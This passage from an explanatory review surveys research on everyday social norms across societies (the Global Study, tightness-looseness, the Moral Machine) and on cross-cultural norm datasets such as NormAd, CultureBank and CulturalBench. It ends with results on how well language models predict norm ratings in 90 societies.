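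The untrained model with three examples did slightly better than NORMCRAFT, but the difference is well within the margin of error. So the human scores support stating the norm first but give little reason to train a special program to do it. A stronger model may make such training even less useful. Without any training for the task, Claude Opus 5.5 produced norms with 84.3% coverage, although their faithfulness, 49.4%, was lower than NORMCRAFT's.

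Results on other tests were mixed. On 1,885 requests for advice from the CultureBank collection, coverage hardly changed, and the fine-tuned small model was more faithful than NORMCRAFT (34.9% against 28.1%). On SafeWorld, the same norm-stating program improved all 14 models that received its norms, and the smallest gained the most. A large model that already scored 99.3% on a set of multiple-choice questions did slightly worse with the extra guidance.

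When a norm is stated in words, a user can read it and object. If a chatbot tells the host that guests here expect a second offer, she can reply that tonight's guest grew up in the one-offer town. Zhang and colleagues recommend that applications allow this. But a wrong norm can lead directly to a wrong reply. The system doesn't indicate how confident it is, and it has no procedure for norms that conflict.

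### Scores and service

CRISP and NORMCRAFT produced answers to written scenarios that scored better, but this does not establish better conduct in deployment. Zhang and colleagues state that their measures do not capture whether the advice benefits users or whether a community endorses it. The scenarios also supply the relevant details, whereas a real host might ask only whether to clear the table, without mentioning that her guest has refused once or where the guest is from. To advise her well, a chatbot would have to ask for these details, which neither benchmark allows it to do.

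## How much do everyday norms differ between societies?

Survey evidence suggests that how acceptable people find ordinary public behaviour depends much more on the situation than on the country. For example, people in most places accept laughing at a party and object to it at a funeral. The differences between societies are smaller, but they follow a pattern. They may be larger for table manners, greetings and gifts, which the main survey did not cover.

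### The Global Study of Everyday Norms

For *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) surveyed 25,422 adults in 90 societies between July 2023 and May 2024. They combined 15 behaviours with ten situations to make 150 scenarios. The behaviours included arguing, crying, eating, flirting, singing and using a mobile phone. The situations included a funeral, a library, a job interview, a bus and a party. Most of these behaviours and situations came from an older survey reported in *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures* (Gelfand, 2011). Because every behaviour appears in every situation, the researchers could separate the effect of the behaviour from that of the situation.

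Each participant rated a random selection of scenarios on a six-point scale from "extremely inappropriate" to "extremely appropriate", which the researchers coded from −2.5 to +2.5. On average, 54 people in each society rated each scenario.

People in different societies largely agreed on which scenarios were most and least acceptable. Eriksson and colleagues conclude that norms vary far more between situations than between societies. A mundane act judged acceptable or unacceptable at home will therefore usually be judged the same way abroad.

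Figures in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) imply that societies' average ratings of a scenario have a standard deviation of roughly 0.6 points. If the averages follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of societies are within 0.6 points of the middle. About a fifth of the variance is noise from the limited number of raters. A half-point difference matters little for shouting at a funeral, which hardly anyone accepts, but it can determine whether a borderline act counts as acceptable.

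### Vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking sense

The researchers also asked participants what the main problem would be for someone who disapproved of a scenario. Participants could answer that it was vulgar, it was inconsiderate, it lacked sense, it had some other problem, or nobody would disapprove. To see whether societies agreed, the researchers divided them in half by their moral values and compared the answers.

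| Concern | A scenario that raises it | Correlation between the two halves | Variation that the behaviour alone does not explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulgar | Kissing in a job interview | 0.96 | 9% |
| Inconsiderate | Laughing out loud in a library | 0.92 | 60% |
| Lacking sense | Reading a newspaper at the cinema | 0.88 | 79% |

A correlation of 1 would mean the two halves ranked and spaced the scenarios identically, so these figures show very close agreement. The last column shows how much each concern depends on the situation. People mostly find the same acts vulgar wherever they happen, but whether they find an act inconsiderate depends heavily on who is nearby and what those people are trying to do.

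These concerns also predict how each behaviour's rating changes from place to place, with a correlation of −0.95 for concerns about inconsiderateness and lack of sense. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants could answer that "nobody would disapprove". If most of them choose that answer, few can name a problem, and the scenario will naturally get a high rating. The agreement between the two halves is more informative, because it means that people with different values tend to see the same problem in the same act.

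### What predicts the differences

The moral values came from nine short dilemmas. In one, someone must either cause pain to another person or be disloyal to their kin. Eriksson and colleagues call a society's morality more *individualistic* if its members tend to put protecting individuals ahead of loyalty, authority and purity. Scores ranged from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden.

Societies with higher individualism scores were more permissive overall. Each extra point on the score went with an average rating 0.28 points higher, which implies a gap of about 0.9 points, nearly one step on the rating scale, between Ethiopia and Sweden. The type of behaviour had a smaller effect, with the extra permissiveness greatest for vulgar behaviour and weaker for behaviour that was inconsiderate or lacked sense in its setting. The difference between societies should therefore be larger for swearing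 at dinner than for shouting over other guests.

The result for senseless behaviour probably reflects a suspicion of anything unusual, because it almost disappeared when the researchers accounted for how common participants thought each scenario was. People in individualistic societies gave uncommon behaviour relatively low ratings, even though these societies place the most weight on liberty.

The main pattern held when the researchers controlled for national income and for how close societies are in geography and language. It is still a correlation, so it does not establish that a society's values produce its norms.

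### Changes over twenty years

Gelfand's data are from 2000 to 2003, so Eriksson and colleagues could compare ratings of 12 behaviours two decades apart. Their main comparison covers 22 societies. The table shows the behaviours whose ratings changed most, along with cursing and kissing.

| Behaviour | Average change in rating | Societies in which it became more acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Crying | +0.56 | 22 of 22 |
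| Listening to music on headphones | +0.48 | 21 of 22 |
| Eating | +0.28 | 19 of 22 |
| Reading a newspaper | +0.20 | 20 of 22 |
| Cursing | +0.09 | 13 of 22 |
| Kissing | −0.07 | 8 of 22 |
| Laughing | −0.19 | 9 of 22 |
| Arguing | −0.31 | 3 of 22 |
| Flirting | −0.34 | 4 of 22 |

Norms became very slightly more permissive overall, and most behaviour that was unacceptable twenty years ago still is. But crying became more acceptable in every society, and arguing became less acceptable in almost all. A dataset that used the older ratings would understate how acceptable it is to use headphones and overstate how acceptable it is to flirt.

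Eriksson and colleagues expected people to become more tolerant of vulgar behaviour and less tolerant of inconsiderate behaviour. Ratings of both fell, so only the second prediction was right. The researchers suggest that people now object to vulgarity because it offends others. Barksdale, in *We're getting more tolerant*, describes this as a move from "you're embarrassing yourself" to "you're making others uncomfortable".

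The explanation is plausible, but it does not fit every behaviour. Eriksson and colleagues give flirting and cursing as examples of vulgar behaviour that became less acceptable, yet the average rating for cursing rose slightly. The rating for flirting fell much further than the rating for kissing, and greater awareness of sexual harassment could explain this difference without any general change in attitudes to vulgarity. Two surveys are also too few to tell whether the changes were gradual or recent.

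### Who answered, and about what

The participants were mostly young and educated, with an average age of 27. On average across societies, students made up 70% of the sample. Researchers recruited participants through email, social media and survey companies, so the samples do not represent whole populations.

There is some evidence that the samples are still useful for comparing societies. Their average views on homosexuality, abortion and divorce correlated at 0.72 with those in nationally representative surveys, and the strength of religious belief correlated at 0.81. Students and non-students also had very similar scores for individualistic morality. In 54 societies with enough students, the students' average ratings of everyday behaviour correlated at 0.98 with those of the full sample, but this is weak evidence because the full sample includes the same students. None of these checks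 can show how groups such as elderly farmers judge everyday behaviour.

The choice of behaviours is a bigger problem for anyone interested in manners. *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States*, an earlier related study, defines an everyday behaviour as one that most people could perform almost anywhere. This lets researchers compare laughing on a bus with laughing at a funeral. But it rules out greetings, gifts and second helpings, which need a particular occasion or another person's cooperation, and these are the customs that travellers worry about. In Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025), Strimling describes a "deep and widespread commonality" in how people view right and wrong in everyday life. Fifteen behaviours, chosen partly because people can do them anywhere, are not enough to support such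 a broad claim.

### Tight and loose cultures

Societies can agree on what is inappropriate but differ in how they treat people who do it. Gelfand calls a culture *tight* if it has many strong norms and little tolerance for breaking them, and *loose* if it has weak norms and high tolerance. She and her collaborators asked 6,823 people in 33 nations how much they agreed with six statements, such as "People in this country almost always comply with social norms". *Individual costs and community benefits*, a paper on public health, gives China and Singapore as examples of tighter countries and the United States and Brazil as examples of looser ones.

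Participants also rated 12 behaviours in 15 situations. If they accepted few of the behaviours in a library, for example, the library counted as a highly constrained situation. Gelfand expected everyday situations to be more constrained in tight nations, and people there to be more cautious and better at controlling their impulses as a result.

Gelfand traces tightness to threats such as war, disease, scarce resources and crowding. People facing these threats need to coordinate closely, so they enforce norms more strictly. She and her colleagues tested this with historical records, including population density in 1500 and territorial conflicts from 1918 to 2001, and found that nations with more threats tended to be tighter. Tighter nations also tend to have more autocratic governments, more restricted media and more religious populations. Gelfand regards all of these as parts of one system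 in which institutions and norms reinforce each other. It is hard to separate causes from effects in a comparison of 33 nations.

A nation's average is a poor guide to any one person, because only about 13% of the variation in answers to the six statements was between nations. The rest was between people in the same nation or was measurement error. Regions within a nation also differ, and according to *Where You Are Is Who You Are?*, Mississippi and Alabama are among the tightest American states and California and Oregon are among the loosest. National averages are fairly stable over time. Across 26 societies, Gelfand's scores correlate at 0.71 with scores from the Global Study two decades later.

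Tightness measures how strict people are about norms, but not which norms they have. A town where hosts are expected to offer once and a town where they are expected to ask again could be equally tight. A host who made the wrong number of offers would then face the same disapproval in both, but knowing this would not help her choose the right number.

### Whom should a self-driving car spare?

The Moral Machine is a website that asks visitors what a self-driving car should do when it cannot avoid killing someone. In *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Each session presented 13 accidents, and in each one the visitor chose whether the car should stay on course or swerve. The victims differed in number, species, age, sex, fitness and social status, in whether they were passengers or pedestrians,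 and in whether they were crossing legally.

The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare a young character than an old one, averaged over the other features of the accidents.

The researchers then compared 130 countries that had at least 100 respondents each. A computer program grouped countries with similar preferences into three clusters:

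- **Western:** North America and much of Europe.
- **Eastern:** countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Pakistan.
- **Southern:** Central and South America, and some territories formerly under French leadership.

According to *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, respondents in the Western cluster of countries were much more likely than others to strongly prefer saving more lives. But people in all parts of the world shared the same basic preferences. The clusters may look more distinct than they are, because the researchers put all nine preferences on a common scale before grouping countries, so a preference that hardly varied between countries counted as much as one that varied widely.

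The study's *Reporting summary* (2018) describes the website's visitors as internet users who chose to visit and contribute, so they were not a representative sample of any country. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (2020), a smaller study by many of the same researchers, gives some support to the general pattern. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues analysed 70,000 responses to three dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. The pattern of preferences was the same in every country, though their strength varied substantially.

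Having to choose between two outcomes also affected the results. *Life and death decisions*, a reply to the Moral Machine, reports an experiment that gave some participants the extra option of treating both groups equally. When participants had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was available. Without that option, a researcher could easily mistake a reluctant choice for a belief that women's lives matter more. This problem affects any dataset that makes annotators choose between two actions without letting them reject the comparison.

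### Cooperation in 60 societies

The strongest case for common ground comes from anthropology. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. The theory draws on the mathematics of situations in which everyone can gain by working together. These situations pose several distinct problems, and the theory predicts that people will consider the solution to each one morally good. The solutions include helping relatives, helping one's group and returning favours.

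The researchers tested the prediction on ethnographic accounts of 60 societies, drawn from more than 600 sources. Ethnographic accounts describe a society's way of life and are usually written by anthropologists who have lived there. They cover a much wider range of ways of life than a survey of students can. In Quartz's *The seven moral rules that supposedly unite humanity*, Curry concludes that "everyone everywhere shares a common moral code."

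Curry's evidence suggests that people share a set of values, but not that they rank them in the same order or would make the same decisions. Two societies may both admire loyalty to relatives and concern for strangers, but disagree about what to do when a relative has cheated a stranger. The Global Study included dilemmas of this kind, and the answers differed considerably between societies.

### Shared values, different acts

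Eriksson and colleagues argue that norms differ because societies give different weight to the same concerns, not because behaviour has a different meaning in each place. This explanation works well for laughing or eating, which people everywhere can recognise, but less well for conduct that depends on a local code, such as the number of koi on a Japanese gift. A giver who does not know the code can cause offence even if giver and recipient care equally about kindness.

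Offering a second helping is similar. Hosts in both invented towns may care equally about their guest's comfort, but a first "No, thank you" means something different in each. It is therefore inconsiderate to offer again in the one-offer town, and to take the dish away in the ask-again town.

The right act also depends on the situation. At a buffet in the ask-again town, guests might serve themselves and expect no offers. If researchers asked people in both towns whether a host should look after her guests, almost everyone would agree. If they asked whether she should offer more stew after one refusal, people in the two towns would give opposite answers. Both surveys would be accurate, but a serving robot could use only the second to decide what to do with the dish.

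## How are the norms of many cultures put into one dataset?

A dataset that covers many societies has to keep their answers separate, as with the two dinner towns. If it pools them, the ratings are less accurate for societies that supply fewer annotators. Suppose an act's average rating is +1.5 in society A and −1.5 in society B, on the Global Study's scale from −2.5 to +2.5. With equal numbers of annotators from each, the pooled rating is 0, which is 1.5 points off for both. With 90 annotators from A and 10 from B, it is +1.2, which is 0.3 points off for A and 2.7 for B. Adding a few foreign annotators to a mostly American dataset therefore makes the pooled ratings only slightly more accurate for those annotators' societies.

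Each norm can be tagged with a country, but someone then has to supply norms for dozens of countries. *CULTUREMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 375 papers on culture and language technology, over half of them from 2025, and describes two common ways of making datasets. Some builders adapt books, websites and other existing material, and have people write or check the items. Others have a language model draft the content and people correct it.

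### Reworking an etiquette guide

*NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) starts from the Cultural Atlas, a guide that several Australian organisations publish to teach Australians about other cultures. The guide's compilers interview members of each community, then have community experts, religious leaders and academics check the entries. The etiquette pages list about five to ten norms per country on each topic, such as dining or visiting.

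GPT-4 turned these norms into short scenes without place names. For each topic in each country, it wrote three scenes in which a character follows a norm, three in which a character breaks one, and three to which the country's norms do not apply. In one scene for Egypt, Michael empties his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal. According to the guide, guests in Egypt should leave a little food as a sign of abundance, so the scene's label is "No", meaning unacceptable.

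After several rounds of automatic checks, the dataset had 2,633 scenes from 75 countries. Online workers then reviewed 300 of them and confirmed 84.2% of the details on average. The workers came from the United States, Mexico and India, so for most countries they could confirm that a scene matched the guide, but not that the guide was right. The neutral scenes also depend on the assumption that no norm applies if the guide doesn't mention one. This may be wrong, because a guide for Australian readers may leave out much that local people take for granted.

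Rao and colleagues tested models with different amounts of help. Given the relevant rule, GPT-4 labelled 87.6% of the scenes correctly, but it had an advantage because it had written the scenes. The next-best model scored 81.8%, and two graduate students scored 95.6% on a sample. Given only the country's name, the best model scored 51–56%. Models did worst on gifts, because those norms specify details such as number and colour. These results are now dated, but developers still reuse the norms.

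### Collecting comments from social media

A guide contains what its editors chose to include. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *CultureBank*, wanted the everyday detail that people mention online, and the disagreement that guides tend to smooth over. They built most of their collection from TikTok:

1. They gathered 720,000 English comments from 2019 to 2023 on videos tagged as being about cultural differences or culture shock. A program kept the 400,000 that seemed relevant.
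2. A language model extracted the cultural group, the setting and the behaviour from each comment. It also marked whether the comment agreed that the group behaves this way.
3. Another program grouped similar statements and dropped groups with fewer than five. To bring opposite claims together, the researchers could convert "Japanese people do not tip", marked 1 for agreement, into "Japanese people tip", marked 0.
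4. A second language model summarised each group of statements as one entry. The average of the marks became the entry's agreement level.
5. Filters and human reviewers removed offensive material and personal information.

This process produced 11,754 entries about 730 cultural groups, and a similar process on Reddit produced another 11,236. In one entry, Norwegians eat sweets only on Saturdays (agreement level 0.8). In another, customers in Australia are not expected to tip (0.5). The groups include some that a list of countries would omit, such as Californians, Italian Americans and international students.

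The agreement levels are a good idea, but they rest on little evidence. In the test portion of Shi and colleagues' collection, 79% of the entries were each based on 20 comments or fewer. The commenters may also be tourists. Reviewers could trace 93% of a sample of TikTok entries to related material online, but this is a much weaker check than asking whether the entries are true.

Fine-tuning on the collection raised one model's score on questions about the entries from 66.9 to 68.7, but the fine-tuned model did worse than the original on a separate test of American and Indian judgements.

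### Asking local people to write and check

For *CulturalBench*, Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) asked people for observations from their own experience, such as that people in Singapore reserve a seat by leaving a packet of tissues on it. A chatbot turned each observation into a question with four options, which the contributor could then test on a language model and revise to make it harder. *CulturalTeaming* (2024) describes an earlier version with 252 questions on 34 cultures, which came from one-hour workshops with 45 annotators.

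The later version began with more than 3,000 usable questions. Five people from the relevant country or region answered each one. They could choose several options, say that none was right, or say they did not know. The researchers kept a question only if at least four of the five agreed on an answer, which left 1,696 questions on 45 countries and regions. That is an average of fewer than 40 per country or region, and the topics depend on who wrote the questions. Food accounts for 39% of the Italian questions, and religion for 24% of the Israeli ones.

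Chiu and colleagues also found that multiple-choice questions can make a model look better informed than it is. A program that ignored the question and picked the option most closely associated with the country's name scored 40%, compared with 25% for guessing. They therefore made a harder version in which the model must judge each of the four options true or false. The best model of the time, OpenAI's o1, scored 89.6% on the original version and about 61% on the harder one, while people scored 92.4% on both.

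Questions with more than one right answer were especially hard for the models. For example, a model asked what utensils Chinese people usually eat with may accept chopsticks but wrongly reject spoons. On average, the models scored 49.6% on questions with one right answer and 20.9% on questions with several. People's scores differed by only 6.1 points between the two types.

### Asking people which AI answers they prefer

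Another approach is to show people several replies from chatbots and record which they like best. The PRISM dataset, released in 2024, did this with a demographically balanced group of annotators, using replies from 21 language models in conversations about values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that even 21 models offered too little choice, because their replies express much the same values.

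The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They used two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasise personal autonomy. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests and chose one of four replies to each. Two replies expressed opposite values, one was balanced and one was a language model's usual answer.

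People within every country differed widely, but almost all the English replies from the 21 models the researchers tested leaned secular and towards self-expression. Averaged across models, four replies sampled from the same model included at least one traditional reply only 15% of the time. If a grieving user would like a reply that mentions faith and all four candidates are secular, the dataset cannot record that preference.

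The researchers asked a single model to "generate four responses that represent diverse values" in one go, and the share of sets with a traditional reply rose to 60%. Four standard training methods had done poorly at learning traditional or survival preferences from PRISM's replies, but all four improved when the candidate replies were generated this way.

The researchers then used it to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. Annotators also explained their reasons for 44% of the choices. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of replies, so a researcher can see how their opinions differ.

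Community Alignment is much better evidence of disagreement than a vote among five people. But it records which reply a person likes, which is not the same as a social norm. For example, someone may enjoy blunt answers from a chatbot and still think bluntness is rude.

### Iran and Denmark in depth

Datasets that cover many countries can include only a few dozen norms from each. Researchers who focus on one country can record more of the conditions its norms depend on.

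Saffari, Shafiei and colleagues (2024), in *Can I introduce my boyfriend to my grandmother?*, collected 1,699 Iranian norms. The language model Claude drafted 2,100, and three native speakers of Farsi edited them and removed those that were irrelevant, repetitive or nonsensical. Three annotators then labelled each norm "expected", "normal" (tolerated) or "taboo", and the majority decided. The dataset has separate entries where the label depends on who is acting. For instance, singing loudly and dancing in a bazaar is normal for men but taboo for women. In all, 522 entries specify something about the person, most often gender or religion.

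The annotators agreed much more about what was taboo than about what was normal, which suggests that a dataset of firm prohibitions would be easier to build than one of ordinary manners. They also judged that 44% of the labels would change outside Iran. GPT-4o's F1 score was 0.55 on the norms whose labels would change and 0.61 on the rest. It labelled a woman travelling abroad without her husband's permission as "expected", although the annotators called it taboo.

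The Danish dataset has no fixed set of labels. Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026), in *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment*, took 3,023 dilemmas from *Sara og Monopolet*, a radio programme on which a panel of usually three guests has advised listeners since 2003. In one, a woman discovers that her partner goes for walks with his ex-girlfriend and mentions it only when asked. Software transcribed the recordings and extracted the guests' suggestions, about eight per dilemma, including actions they advised against.

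A language model then received the dilemma alone and answered freely. Other models split its answer into suggestions and matched them with those of the guests. Kostiuk and colleagues calculated two scores:

stated agreement = matches with the same verdict ÷ (model's suggestions + guests' suggestions)

explicit agreement = matches with the same verdict ÷ all matches

Suppose a model makes ten suggestions and the guests make eight. Five match, but in one of those the model recommends an action that the guests advise against. Stated agreement is 4 ÷ 18, or 0.22, and explicit agreement is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.80, so the average is 0.51. Two identical lists would have a stated agreement of only 0.5 if each suggestion matched only its counterpart.

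Mistral Small, a fairly small model, had the highest average score, 0.568. Gemma 3 27B, also much smaller than the leading commercial models, scored 0.522. Its lead over GPT-5 (0.521) and Gemini 3 Flash (0.516) was not statistically significant. Odin Large, from a Danish company, scored 0.484.

Mistral Small's lead does not necessarily mean that it knows Danish manners best, because Kostiuk and colleagues found that it wrote shorter and more general answers. In the worked example, cutting five unmatched suggestions would raise the average from 0.51 to 0.55 without improving any of the advice. The researchers checked individual steps against human judgements, but not whether people would rank the models in the same order. Many of the guests are also celebrities or politicians, who may avoid controversial advice on the radio, and the producers choose dilemmas that will entertain.

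### What a country tag hides

Tagging by country fixes the pooling error between societies A and B, but the same error can occur within each society. An average of +1.5 in society A could mean that everyone chose +1.5, or that 80% chose +2.5 ("extremely appropriate") and 20% chose −2.5 ("extremely inappropriate"). A machine could safely perform the act in the first case, but in the second it would offend one person in five.

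The remedy is to keep the spread of answers, which some datasets do better than others:

| Dataset | What it records when local people disagree |
|---|---|
| NormAd | One label that follows the guide |
| CultureBank | The share of comments that agree |
| CulturalBench | Nothing if fewer than four of five checkers agree, since it drops the question |
| Iranian norms | The majority label, with separate entries for some groups |
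| Danish dilemmas | One combined list of the guests' suggestions |
| Community Alignment | Individual choices, some with reasons |

CulturalBench's rule removes some questions on which a country's people disagree, as well as confused questions. Suppose 70% of a country's people would give a certain answer. If the five checkers are a random sample, the probability that at least four of them give it is 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵, or about 53%. So roughly half of such questions stay in the dataset, where they look just like questions on which everyone agrees. The dataset therefore exaggerates how much people within each country agree.

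Even CultureBank loses some disagreement. Shi and colleagues told the summarizing model to include only the dominant opinion when comments conflicted. The agreement level shows that some people dissented, but the entry omits their views.

A spread also does not show who disagrees with whom. To show that, the dataset has to record conditions such as age, religion or region, as the Iranian one does. But each added condition divides the annotators into smaller groups, and a builder with only five people per country cannot divide them far.

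Most builders therefore use the country as a stand-in for culture. Yerukola and colleagues defend this by arguing that people in a country share some history and experience, and that a country is a practical label for sorting data. This is a reasonable starting point, but it causes problems when a machine treats the label as a fact about a person, such as a dinner guest who grew up elsewhere. Chakraborty and colleagues found that dataset builders rely on such coarse stand-ins more than on theories from social science, which take more work to apply.

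### Who speaks for a culture, and in what language?

CulturalBench's checkers qualified by nationality and by where they mainly lived before the age of 18. This is a sensible way to find people who learned the customs as children, but it admits someone who left the country at 18 and has not been back for decades, and it excludes an immigrant who arrived at 20 and has lived there ever since. For some questions about narrower groups, such as African Americans or people in Wales, the researchers recruited from those groups.

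Local reviewers may also be unrepresentative of the local population. All three annotators of the Iranian norms were Muslims who had grown up in Iran, and only one was a woman. They are well placed to say what most Iranians expect, but less able to judge the entries that apply to religious minorities. A nationally representative sample, like the one Zhang, Milli and their colleagues surveyed, reflects the population better, but it costs far more, and most of the people in it will know little about the customs of any small group.

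Language is another difficulty, since NormAd and CultureBank are entirely in English. Rao and colleagues defend this choice because models have seen more English text, so researchers who test them in English are less likely to mistake a poor command of the language for ignorance of manners. But the comments in CultureBank come only from people who discuss their culture in English.

Saffari and colleagues published their norms in both English and Farsi. Claude translated the Farsi entries, and native speakers checked the translations twice. The language of the norms still affected the results. Adding "in Iran" to the instructions raised GPT-4o's overall F1 score from 0.58 to 0.61 when the norms were in English, but only from 0.57 to 0.58 when they were in Farsi. Zhang and colleagues also found that the models' secular leaning was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and that some models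 gave more traditional replies in Hindi. A model's behaviour in one language is therefore only a rough guide to its behaviour in another.

A translation that has been checked for accuracy can also lose some of what the original conveys. "No, thank you" may be a perfect translation of what the guest says in the ask-again town, but an English reader would not learn from it that she expects another offer.

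### Odd customs and old ones

Posts about culture shock are a poor sample of a culture. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to post when something surprises them, so their collection over-represents striking differences and leaves out what is ordinary or widely shared. They filtered out insults and reviewed doubtful entries by hand, but warn that stereotypes remain. A filter for insults can easily miss a politely worded stereotype. Guides have a similar problem. The Cultural Atlas, for example, gives only the dominant account of each country.

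Norms also go out of date, as the Global Study's comparison over twenty years shows. CultureBank gives the range of years in which people wrote the comments behind each entry, so users can see how old an entry is, but not whether the custom has changed since. Its TikTok comments stop in August 2023. Rao and colleagues suggest letting users state their own norms, which would help a host who knows what her guests expect but not a traveller who doesn't know the local norms.

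Reuse makes both problems harder to correct. Yerukola and colleagues took the norms for their pictures from NormAd, CulturalBench and SafeWorld, another collection from 2024. Yuan and colleagues used NormAd and CulturalBench to train their reward model. A correction to the Cultural Atlas doesn't reach any of these datasets unless somebody updates them. Local people can catch some of the errors by reviewing the norms again. Only 38.6% of the local judgements that Yerukola and colleagues collected passed their quality checks, though a judgement could also fail because the picture was poor.

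### Norms for people and norms for an AI

Almost all of this material describes how people should treat each other. In *Cultural Compass*, Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026) point out that people may expect different behaviour from an AI. Earlier research found that people care less about reciprocity with a machine, and that what they want from one varies between cultures. People may also expect an AI to be more deferential than a person.

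Cheng and colleagues therefore separate norms between people from norms that apply to conversation with the AI itself. A Sudanese norm about arriving on time for gatherings applies only between people, because a chatbot does not attend gatherings, though it can still break the norm indirectly by giving a guest bad advice. A Canadian norm against raising someone's wealth, relationships or politics uninvited belongs to both kinds, since a chatbot can raise these subjects too.

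To test the distinction, the researchers designed 40 prompts for each norm in NormAd, varying what the user wanted, how the norm came into the request, and whether the prompt named the country. Language models then judged whether the replies violated any relevant norms. When the prompt did not name the country, Gemini 2 Flash violated norms between people in 22% of cases, GPT-4o in 15% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 4%. Naming the country reduced Gemini's rate to 16%, left GPT-4o's unchanged and raised Claude's to 7%. All three models are now old, and no human experts checked the judgements, so the figures only demonstrate the method.

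The rates for norms between users and the AI have a deeper problem, because the norms came from a guide to human etiquette and the researchers assumed that some of them also apply to an AI. They acknowledge that existing datasets contain few norms that people hold specifically for an AI. Community Alignment comes closer, because its annotators judged replies that they knew a machine might give, but their choices were more about values than manners.

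Even the norm for offering second helpings might be different when a robot serves the food. A guest in the ask-again town refuses the first offer partly to avoid seeming greedy in front of her host. She may not worry about that with a robot, and may just tell it that she is hungry. To find out, a collector would have to ask guests in both towns about robots as well as hosts.

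## Do language models already know these norms?

In 2018, EthicsNet argued for a dataset on the assumption that machines had nowhere else to learn manners. Developers have since trained language models on vast amounts of text about how people behave, so a curated dataset may repeat much of what the models have already learned. On the evidence so far, they predict American norms very well but are poor at predicting how norms differ between societies.

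### Predicting American ratings

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) uses ratings from 555 Americans of varied age, education and political views. The survey combined 37 behaviours, such as belching, taking a selfie and praying audibly, with 15 situations, such as a bar, a lift and a family dinner. Each participant rated 50 of the 555 resulting scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

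The researchers asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average American rating of each scenario. Its estimates explained 89% of the variation in the real averages. They were off by 0.68 points on average, which was closer than any of the 555 participants' own ratings came. When the researchers rounded the estimates to whole numbers, which is how participants had to answer, GPT-4.5 was still closer than 553 of them. With the same rounding, Gemini 2.5 Pro was closer than 98.7% of participants, GPT-5 than 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 than 96.0%.

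The comparison favours the models, because they had to predict the average while the participants gave their own opinions. A woman who dislikes selfies on buses may know that most people don't mind them, but her low rating counts as an error. Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate appropriateness are largely reporting a shared standard. That is probably true of belching in church and less true of borderline cases. They suggest a fairer test in which people also predict the average. The study is therefore strong evidence that models can predict American norms, but weaker evidence that they do so better than Americans could.

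Some of the errors were large. Participants rated reading in church 6.43 on average, while GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73, perhaps because participants were thinking of hymn books and scripture. All four models also underrated mumbling at the cinema, which is the considerate way to talk there even though mumbling sounds bad in general.

The models tended to err in the same direction, and their errors correlated at 0.29 to 0.60. This is a problem for any dataset in which one model checks another's work, because the checker may make the same mistake.

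### Two ways to get differences wrong

In 2026, Eriksson and colleagues set a harder task, using the Global Study's ratings of 150 scenarios in 90 societies. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average rating people from each society would give each scenario, on the survey's scale from −2.5 to +2.5. They asked each model every question five times and averaged the answers.

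A model can misjudge how much societies differ, and it can also misjudge which societies are more permissive. The researchers measured the first error with *compression*, which is the standard deviation of the model's estimates across societies divided by that of the survey averages. A value below 1 means that the model makes societies look too similar. They measured the second error with the correlation between the estimates and the survey averages across societies, which is 1 if the model reproduces the pattern perfectly and about 0 if its pattern is unrelated to the real one.

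The following ratings of a single scenario, such as eating on a bus, are invented:

| | Society A | Society B | Society C | Society D | Compression | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | −0.90 | −0.30 | +0.30 | +0.90 | | |
| Model 1 | −0.45 | −0.15 | +0.15 | +0.45 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Model 2 | +0.30 | −0.90 | +0.90 | −0.30 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Model 3 | −0.45 | +0.45 | +0.15 | −0.15 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

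Model 1 has the societies in the right order but halves the distances between them. Model 2 has the right amount of variation but assigns it to the wrong societies. Model 3 makes both mistakes, and the real models were most like Model 3.

### Results for 90 societies

The first two columns of results below are averages over the 150 scenarios. The third is the correlation across scenarios within each society, averaged over the 90 societies.

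| Model | Compression | Correlation across societies | Correlation within a society |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

The models estimated differences between societies at less than half their measured size. Some of the measured variation is noise from the limited number of raters, but correcting for it raised the ratio of estimated to measured differences only to 0.47–0.54. Correlations across societies between the survey and the models' answers rose to 0.26–0.40 after correcting for noise in both.

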